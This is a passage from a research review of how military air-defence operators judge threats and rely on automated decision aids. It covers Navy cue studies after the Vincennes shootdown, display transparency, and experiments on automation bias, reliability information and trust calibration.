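After the attack on the *Stark* and the *Vincennes* shootdown, the U.S. Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. One of its displays listed the evidence for and against the crew's current assessment of an aircraft, to make crews less likely to fire on a friendly or neutral one. Experienced Navy users thought the software that ranked threats for this display was too simple. The studies that Liebhaber and Feher summarise examined how people judge threats, in order to improve the software.

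### How Navy crews judge an aircraft

The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. The researchers weighted each of the 18 cues by how often participants used it and how early they turned to it. A participant typically used between 6 and 13 cues for one aircraft. The six most heavily weighted cues were, in order, the aircraft's probable country of origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a commercial air route, and radar emissions. Participants seemed to consider these in groups, with origin and IFF first and radar emissions last.

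Participants chose which cues to check mainly according to what they thought the aircraft was. Liebhaber and Feher call the set of expectations for each type of aircraft a template. A template for an airliner, for example, holds the cues worth checking, the range of values an airliner should show on each, and a starting threat rating. The better an aircraft fitted its template, the lower participants rated the threat. Anything that makes a friendly aircraft look unusual can therefore make it look more dangerous, even a fault in the observer's own equipment, such as the *Gettysburg*'s failing IFF.

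In the model Liebhaber and Feher built from these results, the operator checks the six main cues first and looks at others only if one of the six is out of range. This saves time when a crew has many tracks to watch. But if crews work this way, an attacker that matched an airliner on all six cues would escape further checks.

The researchers found no evidence that participants switched to a different template when a cue didn't fit. In about 36% of these cases, participants reconciled the odd reading with their template, either by finding another cause for it or by guessing at what the pilot was trying to do. Participants often changed the threat rating, particularly when the conflict was in one of the six main cues. They seem to have been more willing to revise their judgment of how dangerous an aircraft was than their judgment of what kind of aircraft it was.

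These studies bear on the "scenario fulfillment" theory of the *Vincennes* shootdown. Their participants also held on to their first idea, even though they weren't in a gun battle, so extreme stress may not be necessary to explain why the crew kept the F-14 label. But the studies concern how people interpret readings, so they don't explain why an operator misreported a climbing aircraft as descending.

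### What officers wanted on the display

A typical combat information centre at the time had more than 20 consoles with up to eight kinds of interface, and crews still copied critical data onto whiteboards and notepads. Liebhaber and Feher based their guidelines for a better display on their own studies, conversations with air-defence officers, and earlier interviews by Miller and colleagues in 1992 and Rummel in 1995.

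Under these guidelines, selecting a track opens a window next to it on the map. The window shows the threat rating, how it has changed, and every cue the software used to compute it, with each cue's measured value. The most important cues come first. Each has a bar showing how far it raised or lowered the rating, so an officer could see, for example, that altitude had mattered more than radar emissions. A separate list ranks all the tracks.

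The bars are there to keep officers from relying too heavily on the first few cues. Liebhaber and Feher recognised that listing cues by importance would not prevent this, although it matches how officers think. In the earlier interviews, officers had asked for other things that might also help: raw data to verify the system's conclusions, a way to compare alternative explanations, and base rates showing how typical an event was. For example, an officer who sees that most aircraft leaving a certain airfield at 7 a.m. are airliners has a reason to doubt an F-14 label.

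Officers also asked for ratings of "High", "Medium" and "Low" instead of numbers, and thought three levels were enough. Words may be easier to read quickly, but two tracks can both be "High" while one is much more urgent, so an officer would still need the ranked list. The officer also cannot tell from a rating how often ratings at that level are correct.

Operators also asked for a history of each aircraft's track numbers. On the *Vincennes*, this would have shown anyone who selected the airliner that track 4131 had previously been 4474. It might not have helped an operator who entered 4474 and got the Navy aircraft that now had that number, unless the display also warned that the number had been reassigned. Liebhaber and Feher had not studied either kind of history, and they called for a usability study before anyone settled how the display should look.

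### The Swedish studies of transparency

*On visualizing threat evaluation configuration processes* (Riveiro, Lebram and Warston, 2014) states, almost word for word, that operators must trust, configure and understand their support systems because they bear the ultimate responsibility. This is a good argument about fairness, since it seems wrong to hold people responsible for the output of a system they had no chance to understand. It doesn't establish that understanding the system improves their decisions, which would need evidence about performance.

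Riveiro and Lebram belonged to a group at the University of Skövde that worked with the Swedish defence company Saab. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues in the group interviewed people who carry out threat evaluation. They asked whether these operators needed more transparency, and how a display might provide it by showing uncertainty and the system's rationale. *Towards future threat evaluation systems* (Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues, 2013) combined a user study with a design proposal and a set of design rules.

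For their 2014 proposal, Riveiro, Lebram and Warston built a prototype that helps users analyse how the parameters behind threat estimates affect the system's behaviour, as they initialise, configure and prepare it. With the prototype, an operator could discover before a mission that swapping the weights on intent and capability reverses the order of two objects, as in the invented example earlier. The researchers evaluated it with military system designers, who presumably understood the parameters better than most operators would.

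The University of Skövde's *WP4*, a project page on airborne threats, also distinguishes uncertain data from missing data. The project asked which kinds of each a system should show, and when. For example, a blank in place of an IFF reply could mean that the aircraft did not answer, that nobody queried it, or that the ship's receiver is broken. An operator who sees only the blank has to guess which of these happened, and they call for different responses.

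However, the project's stated purpose in showing uncertainty is to increase the user's trust. By Lee and See's standard this is the wrong goal, because a display that reveals missing data should sometimes make people trust the system less. *Human-centred automation*, a thesis on fighter aircraft, calls for something closer to calibrated trust. Its guidelines require support systems to indicate the reliability of both their information and their recommendations. The two can differ, since a system may have accurate data on an aircraft's position and still give poor advice about it.

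### Two Gripen pilots

Helldin, Erlandsson and colleagues, in *Situational Adapting System supporting Team Situation Awareness*, interviewed two Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter pilots with between 650 and 1,500 flight hours. The interviews, one focused on teamwork and the other on threats, each took about an hour and used a reconnaissance mission as an example. The pilots said that the time between detecting a potential threat and risking being shot down ranges from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. They judge a threat by its type, its position, how long they have been exposed to it, and how reliable the information about it is.

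The pilots doubted that a system could do this for them. They argued that the aircraft has no information about where its pilot intends to fly, so it can't determine whether a threat is in the way. Most research on threat evaluation is about inferring the enemy's intent, but the danger to an aircraft also depends on its own pilot's plans. A missile battery well to the right of the route may pose little danger unless the pilot decides to turn right.

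This objection is less serious for a ground-based system that defends a bridge, because the bridge doesn't move. It also has limits in a fighter, because pilots load a route with waypoints into a mission support system before take-off, and the two pilots said that large departures from the plan are uncommon. Software could judge threats against that route. It would be most likely to make mistakes when the pilot abandons the route, and a new threat is a common reason to abandon it. The researchers suggest showing several defensive actions, along with how each affects the chance of survival, and letting the pilot choose.

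The pilots also wanted data labeled for quality before team members shared it over the data link. One said it mattered more for each pilot's picture to be correct than for all the pictures to match. This makes sense, since sharing can spread one sensor's mistake to the whole team. A label would help most if it described the particular measurement, because some kinds of threat are harder to detect than others.

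Operators asked for less information on the screen, but also wanted help remembering recent events. For example, a missile launched at them 60 seconds ago may still be on its way. When they return to an area, they want to see threats detected there earlier, if the stored data are good. These requests conflict, so somebody has to decide what to remove.

### Radar and counter-drone operators

*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a Chalmers University thesis written with Saab, tested a filter that adapts what a radar operator sees. With the filter, participants under high workload performed better, knew more about the situation and felt more in control. Under low workload, their performance and awareness were about the same with or without it, but they felt more in control without it. Operators may therefore need to know what a filter has hidden and how to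 turn it off, at least when they have time to look at everything.

Air traffic controllers provide a civilian comparison. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while two software agents managed a simulated sector. The display marked which other aircraft an agent considered relevant. The controllers noticed that one agent was treating a faster aircraft as at risk of catching up with a slower one, although the difference was only 12 knots. From this they could tell that the agent was too cautious, without seeing its code. An air-defence officer might diagnose a bad threat ranking in a similar way, but would usually have less time to do it.

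Counter-drone crews have to tell small drones from birds and other aircraft, often within a few tens of seconds. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, draw lessons from trials of equipment from several manufacturers. They recommend showing the age and uncertainty of each track on the main map, for example with a symbol that fades as its data get older. Small bars can show how much each sensor contributes to the system's confidence. Selecting a track should immediately point a camera at it, so that the operator gets a second source of evidence without searching through menus.

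They also want operators to know which conditions can keep sensors from detecting drones. Radio detectors may miss a drone that flies autonomously, because it may send no signal to its pilot. Rain weakens some radar signals, and fog affects cameras. The display should therefore always show visibility, wind and radio congestion near the map. Operators who know these limits are less likely to assume that no drones are present just because the screen shows none.

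Doroftei and colleagues recommend that when the software changes a track's classification, it should give a short reason, such as which sensor caused the change. They report that operators who saw these reasons calibrated their trust more accurately and second-guessed the system less. They also describe "clear, measurable impact" from quick camera control and from collecting the evidence in one place. But they give no participant numbers or effect sizes, partly to protect the anonymity of the trials, so it is hard to tell how large these benefits were.

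They also recommend that the screen show live estimates of the system's detection probability and false-alarm rate, but the detection probability is difficult to estimate live. Operators can identify false alarms by checking each alert, but they have no count of the drones that nobody detected. The detection estimate would have to come from earlier tests or a model, and operators would need to know how closely current conditions match those tests.

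Researchers also warn that a convenient explanation can discourage checking. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of raw data for detecting cyber-attacks on drones. It suggests that the assistant's fluent answers may have led people to accept explanations without inspecting the evidence. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) take a legal approach to counter-drone systems, using scenarios to work out requirements that would give operators "justified trust" in machine learning.

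### How far to rely on what operators ask for

Two pilots can show that a need exists, but not how common it is. Only one of the Gripen interviews concentrated on threats, so the doubts about automated threat evaluation may come largely from one conversation. The researchers also noticed that the pilots kept considering what would be feasible to build, which may have limited what the pilots asked for.

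Liebhaber and Feher had more participants, but the correlation they found between their algorithm's ratings and those of experienced officers is still imprecise. It seems to rest on only about ten data points, given its p-value of 0.022. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which means the algorithm might agree with experts very closely or hardly at all.

Asking operators to rate their information needs doesn't narrow the list much. In an earlier survey by Endsley, which the Gripen study cites, pilots rated most information as "important" or "very important" for air combat. Displaying everything they rated that highly would produce the kind of crowded screen that the Gripen pilots complained about.

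Operators' opinions also change with use. The Gripen study describes a Dutch system that automatically released decoys and started jamming, and proposed manoeuvres to the pilot. Pilots who tried a prototype in a simulator liked it more afterwards, and an observer rated their awareness of the situation higher when they used it. Asking pilots only beforehand would have underestimated the system's appeal. The observer's ratings are some evidence that the system was better, though the pilots' greater enthusiasm doesn't prove it.

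Operators may need the information they ask for, but providing it can have drawbacks. *Transparency for future semi-automated systems* found that transparency can improve operators' performance and trust calibration, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions. *Influence of meta-information on decision-making* (Riveiro, Helldin and Falkman, 2014) examined such effects in four studies. A pilot with a few seconds left may do better with less information, even after asking for more in an interview.

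Interviews also miss some needs because operators can't ask to be told about a problem they don't know exists. The Patriot crew at Dhahran would probably not have asked for a display of clock error. On the *Gettysburg*, those on duty believed IFF was working, so they had no reason to request a warning that it wasn't. Accident inquiries can reveal such needs, so a list of what operators need to know should draw on both interviews and inquiries.

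### What to know, and when

The Gripen pilots asked for labels showing the quality of the input data, and the officers in Rummel's interviews wanted the raw data so they could check the system against it. Doroftei and colleagues add that operators need to know how old the data is. Operators also need to know whether two displays use separate sensors or repeat the same track.

Operators say they need to know which rules and weights the system is using. Liebhaber and Feher want the display to show every cue behind a rating and how much it contributed. Riveiro, Lebram and Warston want users to explore the effects of the parameters beforehand. Operators also need to know the degree of automation, which the tactical director had not taken into account when the F/A-18 was shot down in 2003.

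Operators say they need to know **what the system cannot detect**. Doroftei and colleagues give autonomous drones and bad weather as examples. The Gripen pilots point to their own intentions, which the software cannot detect unless someone enters them.

**Operators say they need to know when the system tends to err.** The officers Miller and colleagues interviewed wanted base rates, and Doroftei and colleagues recommend providing estimates of detection and false-alarm rates. Patriot's history suggests that crews also need specifics, such as which friendly aircraft the system might mistake for a missile.

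**What has changed.** Navy officers asked to see earlier threat ratings and track numbers. Doroftei and colleagues recommend replaying the last 15 to 30 seconds, giving the reasons for each reclassification, and using short prompts to give successive shifts the same view of the system's status. The case for reporting changes since the last mission comes mainly from accidents, such as the one involving the *Gettysburg*, whose equipment had been getting worse.

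The studies contain less about when operators should learn these things, so the following division is a judgement based on how much time each stage allows.

| What to know | In training | Before a mission | During an engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and their quality | How each sensor works and fails | Known faults, missing codes and broken links | Old or missing data, and sensors that disagree |
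| Rules and weights | How the ranking should react when an aircraft turns or climbs | Current settings, asset priorities and degree of automation | Which cues moved this track up or down |
| What the system cannot detect | Objects that it misses or confuses | Effects of the day's weather, terrain and radio conditions | Loss of a sensor or part of its coverage |
| When it tends to err | Practice with false alarms and missed threats | How common hostile objects are likely to be | Signs that this track may be a known type of error |
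| What has changed | What new software does differently | New settings and faults since the last watch | Changes in identity, rating or track number, and the reason |

Most of the learning has to happen in the first two stages. An officer can read "IFF data 40 seconds old" during an engagement, but can learn why that matters only through training. Doroftei and colleagues suggest building short practice exercises into the interface itself, so that operators can discover its pitfalls before they go on duty.

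A briefing before the mission can cover settings and faults that are too complicated to explain during an engagement. The Gripen pilots already receive one, in which the flight leader sets out the criteria for abandoning the mission or switching to another plan. An air-defence crew could use a similar briefing to agree when to stop relying on its support system. For example, the crew might decide not to treat a missing IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile if IFF has been failing.

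The engagement column is still too long for one person to take in within ten seconds. A crew can divide it, with the air picture manager watching the inputs and the fire control officer looking at the reasons for a rating. The air picture manager then has to tell the fire control officer about any bad input before the officer gives the order to fire.

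## Experiments on telling operators how reliable the system is

To test whether operators benefit from knowing how often a support system is wrong, researchers tell some people how reliable an automated aid is, let others find out for themselves, and compare how the two groups use it. Most of these experiments use a simpler task than air defence, in which a person decides whether a soldier or an aircraft is friendly or hostile, with advice from an aid that is sometimes wrong.

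### Trust after visible errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a U.S. Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the automated aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err.

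The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they weren't warranted. Explaining errors can make them seem excusable, but it doesn't make them less frequent. An officer who learns that heavy clutter can cause radar errors has a reason to excuse them, but still doesn't know whether the radar is wrong one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

### Measuring reliance separately from trust

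A questionnaire can measure trust, but it can't show whether somebody used the aid. How often people agree with the aid doesn't show this either, because they may have reached the same answer on their own. Signal detection theory helps by separating sensitivity (how well a person can tell hostile objects from friendly ones) from response bias (how much evidence the person requires before calling an object hostile).

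Researchers estimate both from $H$, the share of hostile objects that a person calls hostile, and $F$, the share of friendly objects that the person calls hostile:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is bias. A bias of zero is neutral, and a negative bias means the person readily calls objects hostile. Someone who relies on an aid should have a lower $c$ when the aid flags an object as hostile than when it doesn't.

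How much lower depends on the aid's reliability and on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged object is hostile, $C_F$ the cost of engaging a friendly object and $C_M$ the cost of missing a hostile one. In the standard model, which also assumes that the person's own evidence is independent of the aid's errors, the best bias is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

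The next table applies this to an invented person with a sensitivity of 1.5, for whom both mistakes are equally costly.

| Probability that a flagged object is hostile | Best bias | Flagged hostile objects called hostile | Flagged friendly objects called hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the flag says nothing) | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 60% | −0.27 | 85% | 32% |
| 90% | −1.46 | 99% | 76% |

A person should therefore treat a 60% flag and a 90% flag very differently. Someone whose bias is the same for both isn't using the reliability information, however much they say they trust the aid.

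The best response to a flag also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Following the 90% flag means calling about three-quarters of the flagged friendly objects hostile, which is acceptable only because few flagged objects are friendly. If engaging a friendly object is nine times as bad as missing a hostile one, the best bias for that flag returns to zero, so the person should require as much evidence as they would with no flag and equally bad errors. An operator therefore can't judge how far to rely on a system from a high reliability figure alone.

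### Stating reliability and displaying it

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used response bias to measure reliance on a simulated combat identification aid. Like IFF, such an aid sends a query, in this case from a soldier's rifle to transponders that friendly soldiers wear on their helmets. If there is no reply, the aid can only report the target as unknown.

Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their bias to its reliability more appropriately than those who didn't. Being told the reliability apparently helped more than experience with the aid. Trust was correlated with both beliefs about the aid's reliability and reliance on it, but those beliefs were not directly correlated with reliance. This fits Lee and See's account, in which beliefs affect behaviour through trust, though correlations can't establish that order.

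How the display presents reliability also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared displays that combined a target's identity and the aid's reliability in one place with displays that separated them. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined displays. They were also better at telling targets apart when a random mesh pattern showed reliability than when a pie chart did. In a second experiment, where participants saw still scenes briefly, the mesh had this advantage only when reliability was lower.

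These are differences between ways of showing the same information. A designer who adds a reliability figure somewhere on a crowded screen can't assume operators will take it into account when they look at a target.

In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw continual updates of the aid's confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

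The pilots' results are more relevant to air defence than the students' because the participants were experts and performance included keeping control of the aircraft. An overall reliability figure can help a pilot decide whether to use the aid in general, while a current one can help the pilot decide about the ice on the wings now. But the current figure helps only if the aid's confidence tracks its accuracy. Displaying confidence would make matters worse when a system is wrong but highly confident, as Patriot might have seemed to its crew when it misclassified the Tornado.

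### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

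In most rounds, participants then received advice from what the experimenters described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". Participants had to guess from this description of testing how accurate the adviser was, but the two were unrelated because the experimenters varied at random whether the advice was correct.

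The description had a small effect. Participants were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer after advice from the extensively tested algorithm than from the other one. Overall, they changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Participants' background in AI made more difference. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for those with some background, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

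If that is right, a short introduction to AI could make operators more likely to follow its advice without making them better at judging it. But changing an answer is not necessarily an error, because the advice might have been right. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale. The index also measures knowledge of AI in general. An operator may know a lot about neural networks without knowing which aircraft a particular system tends to misidentify.

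Participants also had little skill at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 (53%) during practice, when guessing would give 50%. It was therefore reasonable for them to follow almost any adviser that seemed better than chance.

Participants who did well in practice used the description more. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the extensively tested algorithm and 16% after advice from the other one. Participants who did badly changed their answers at about the same rate for both. Perhaps people need some competence at a task before they can use information about an adviser's reliability.

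### The same task at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
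| Changed their answer when the adviser had extensive testing | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Unlike the last row, the second-to-last row also counts rounds in which the advice was right. On both measures, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. The rates of changing answers are less certain because the paper's summary statistics give overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice those in its text.

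Cadets responded clearly to the description of the adviser's testing, while civilians hardly did. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to claims about testing helps if they are true, but in this experiment they had no connection with accuracy, so the cadets gained nothing by following the better-tested adviser more often. Relying on such claims could mislead officers if a manufacturer or their own service exaggerates how well a system works, as arguably happened with Patriot after 1991.

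The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them. That gives about 519 rounds with advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the analysis contains 516. The civilian numbers match similarly. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with an answer that was already correct. A cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

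It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task and knew more about AI, although the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for both. No adjustment could remove the effect of timing, because all the civilians took part in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also volunteers from one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries.

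The effect of the time limits alone is unclear in both experiments, because the harder rounds changed both the time available and how much of the aircraft was visible, and always came after the easier ones.

### Soldiers and uncertain threat estimates

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested a display for the U.S. Army. Thirty-six soldiers took part in virtual reality, and the analysis covers 29 of them. A simulated soldier walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing camouflage that blended friendly and enemy patterns to varying degrees. Participants had to decide which side the soldier was on while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

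In one condition, the display only drew a box around the soldier. In the others, it added an estimate from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", shown either as a bar or as ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the soldier came closer.

The researchers predicted that the estimates would reduce errors, but found little evidence that they did. Participants were wrong 40% of the time for distant soldiers and 30% for near ones. The estimates did seem to change which mistakes participants made. The following figures are for soldiers who started at 75 metres in unmixed camouflage.

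| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, participants were cautious about calling a soldier an enemy, and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training on avoiding friendly fire. With an estimate, participants' "enemy" answers were wrong about twice as often. For soldiers who started at 50 metres, the caution remained in all three conditions.

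Gardony and colleagues conclude that participants trust the estimate more when they can't see well. They infer this from the change in bias, which is evidence of reliance and only indirectly of trust. Relying on an aid when one's own view is poor is sensible in principle, but participants seem to have relied on this estimate most when the soldier was far away, which is also when it was least accurate.

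This result is worrying for anyone who expects a display of uncertainty to make soldiers more careful, but it is far from conclusive. The 95% intervals for wrong "enemy" answers overlap, at 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots. The published interval for the bar, 1% to 22%, doesn't contain the estimate of 39%, presumably because of a misprint. A programming error also introduced a variable delay of about a second for distant targets, so the researchers left response times out of the analysis.

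### Wrong answers from an AI assistant

Newer experiments use chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments in which 1,372 participants took an adapted test of whether people think past a tempting first answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, and they did so in more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions determined whether the assistant gave a right or a wrong answer.

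In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with the assistant than without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting its answers uncritically "cognitive surrender".

Surrender can still be a reasonable policy. If the two effects stayed the same regardless of how often the assistant was right, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. But a military user could gain on average and still make a few disastrous errors.

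The second experiment added time pressure. A correct assistant offset some of the resulting loss in performance, while a faulty one reduced accuracy with or without time pressure. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article, reports second-hand that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty assistant instead of overriding it.

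In the third experiment, participants were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each item. This should have let them learn something about the assistant's reliability, and it may have weakened the surrender somewhat, but it didn't eliminate it. So people may keep following a faulty adviser even when they can see some of its mistakes. The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers, by contrast, lost trust in reliable aids after seeing errors. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but people may forgive a persuasive chatbot more easily than an aid that only reports whether a soldier is present.

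Puzzles of this kind are also easier to check than a radar track. A participant can work through the puzzle again, whereas an air-defence officer may have no separate evidence to check.

### Trained crews, rare enemies and lethal decisions

The results from instructor pilots, soldiers and cadets suggest that trained people may handle fallible advice differently from the public, but the evidence is mixed. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, while soldiers appear to have become less cautious when they saw a threat estimate. None of these groups was an air-defence crew, whose members can question each other but can also pass on each other's mistakes.

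The experiments also make system errors unusually common. The advice to cadets and civilians was wrong about half the time, whereas a real crew might handle thousands of tracks without seeing a wrong classification. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often crews would accept a wrong answer from a system that is nearly always right.

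When enemies are rare, operators can't learn from experience how reliable a system is, so a stated figure is more useful to them, but it is also harder to calculate. Suppose a system detects all 30 missiles in a series of tests. Its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a system with that miss rate would detect all 30 in about one series out of twenty. If its makers tell operators only that it detected every missile, the operators will probably think it is more reliable than the tests can show.

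The cadet experiment couldn't examine cases where an aid fails to prompt the person at all, because participants always gave a first answer and could revise it only after receiving advice. It therefore doesn't cover failures like the one at Dhahran, where the system never presented the Scud for a decision.

Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce lethal stakes. Gardony and colleagues displayed points to encourage quick decisions, which reduced the average response time from 15.7 seconds in their earlier study to 3.3 seconds, but losing points is a poor substitute for the risk of killing a colleague or being shot. In combat, fear of fratricide should make operators demand more evidence before firing, while fear for their own lives should make them demand less.

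Operators' expectations may also affect how they interpret a reliability figure. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* lists stress, lack of sleep and poor awareness of the situation among the main contributors to past fratricides, and argues that training must counter mistaken expectations. A crew told that an aid is "90% reliable" may take this as a reason to fire if it has just been warned of an attack, but might think mainly about the other 10% on a quiet night. Experiments would have to vary what people expect, as well as what they know about the aid, to find out how much expectations matter.

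### What a single reliability figure hides

Even a correct reliability figure can mislead, because systems with the same figure can make different kinds of errors. Suppose two systems each classify 180 of 200 objects correctly, making both 90% reliable, and half of the objects are hostile. If all 20 of the first system's errors are false alarms, every object it leaves unflagged is friendly, but so are about 17% of the objects it flags. If all 20 of the second system's errors are misses, every object it flags is hostile, but so are about 17% of the objects it leaves unflagged. An officer should therefore double-check the objects that the first system flags and those that the second does not.

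Sanchez observes in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that research has concentrated on the overall error rate and almost completely ignored how errors are distributed in time. A system that is right 95% of the time might misidentify one track in twenty on every watch, or it might work perfectly for nineteen days and misidentify every track on the twentieth. An officer can be mildly suspicious of each identification from the first system, but with the second mostly needs to know whether the system is failing that day. One confirmed error from the second system should make the officer doubt its other identifications too.

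Real faults are often closer to the second case. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (2008) points out that many failures of real-world automation are systematic. The study therefore looked at how variation in agents' reliability affects trust and reliance, using 60 simulated command teams of one person and two software agents each. The IFF trouble on the *Gettysburg* was a systematic fault. The crew could have learned little from an average over the whole deployment about whether IFF was working that night.

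The system's reliability also depends on the kind of object it is evaluating, as in the earlier example of fast and slow objects. An overall figure therefore holds only for a crew that encounters the same mix of objects that was used in the tests.

A more useful statement would give separate figures for flagged and unflagged objects in the conditions the crew expects, with the number of tests behind each figure and the date of the latest test. The crew could study all the figures beforehand. During an engagement, if the system can detect which conditions it is in, the display could show only the figure that applies to the track the crew is viewing, next to the track's identity.

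## Experiments on showing the system's reasons and uncertainty

An officer can't tell from a reliability figure, even a detailed one, whether the aid is right about the track now on the screen. To judge that, the officer needs to see what the aid based its conclusion on and which of its data are doubtful, and compare this with other evidence. Researchers have tested displays that show this information with naval officers, fighter pilots, civilian defence staff and students. People who could see a system's reasons usually made better use of its correct advice, but they seldom got better at catching its mistakes.

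### What a display can reveal

Many of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, explains that SAT builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean, and project what will happen next. SAT describes what a display must show for an operator to do the same with the software. The examples in this table are invented.

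| Level | What the display shows | Example for one aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | "Suspected hostile, ranked first" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind it, including constraints and trade-offs | "Heading for the air base, no IFF reply" |
| 3 | What the system expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "In range of the base in 80 to 120 seconds" |

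Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and the projected outcome. In the example, an officer shown only these would know how soon the aircraft could attack, but not that its ranking depended on a missing IFF reply.

An earlier model by Lyons, which Bhaskara also describes, focuses more on how a system senses its surroundings. If operators know that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors, they can take over when somebody has compromised those sensors. The *Gettysburg*'s crew needed this kind of knowledge about IFF.

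Level 3 can include uncertainty about the data and uncertainty about the advice, which the guidelines for fighter aircraft also distinguished. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) calls uncertainty about the advice "confidence information" and treats it as separate from transparency. If the display shows only that an input is uncertain, the officer still has to work out how much that matters for the advice.

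### The U.S. Navy's test with experienced officers

The Navy's programme on tactical decisions under stress, TADMUS, produced the test closest to real threat evaluation. Before designing a decision support system, its researchers watched experienced crews handle simulated encounters near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that crews mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first threat assessment whatever they learned later. These errors closely resemble those on the *Vincennes*. The researchers attributed the crews' errors to limited memory and attention and to biases in judgement, which time pressure and ambiguous information made worse.

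Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why crews can rarely tell from one reading what an aircraft is doing. Crews generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat, and worry more about one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be taking aim or may have a harmless reason. With complete data, a crew would use about twelve variables, and changes in these over time are often more informative than their current values. Iran Air 655 climbed from the more worrying altitude range into the ambiguous one as it approached the *Vincennes*, so the trend in its altitude was more useful than any single reading.

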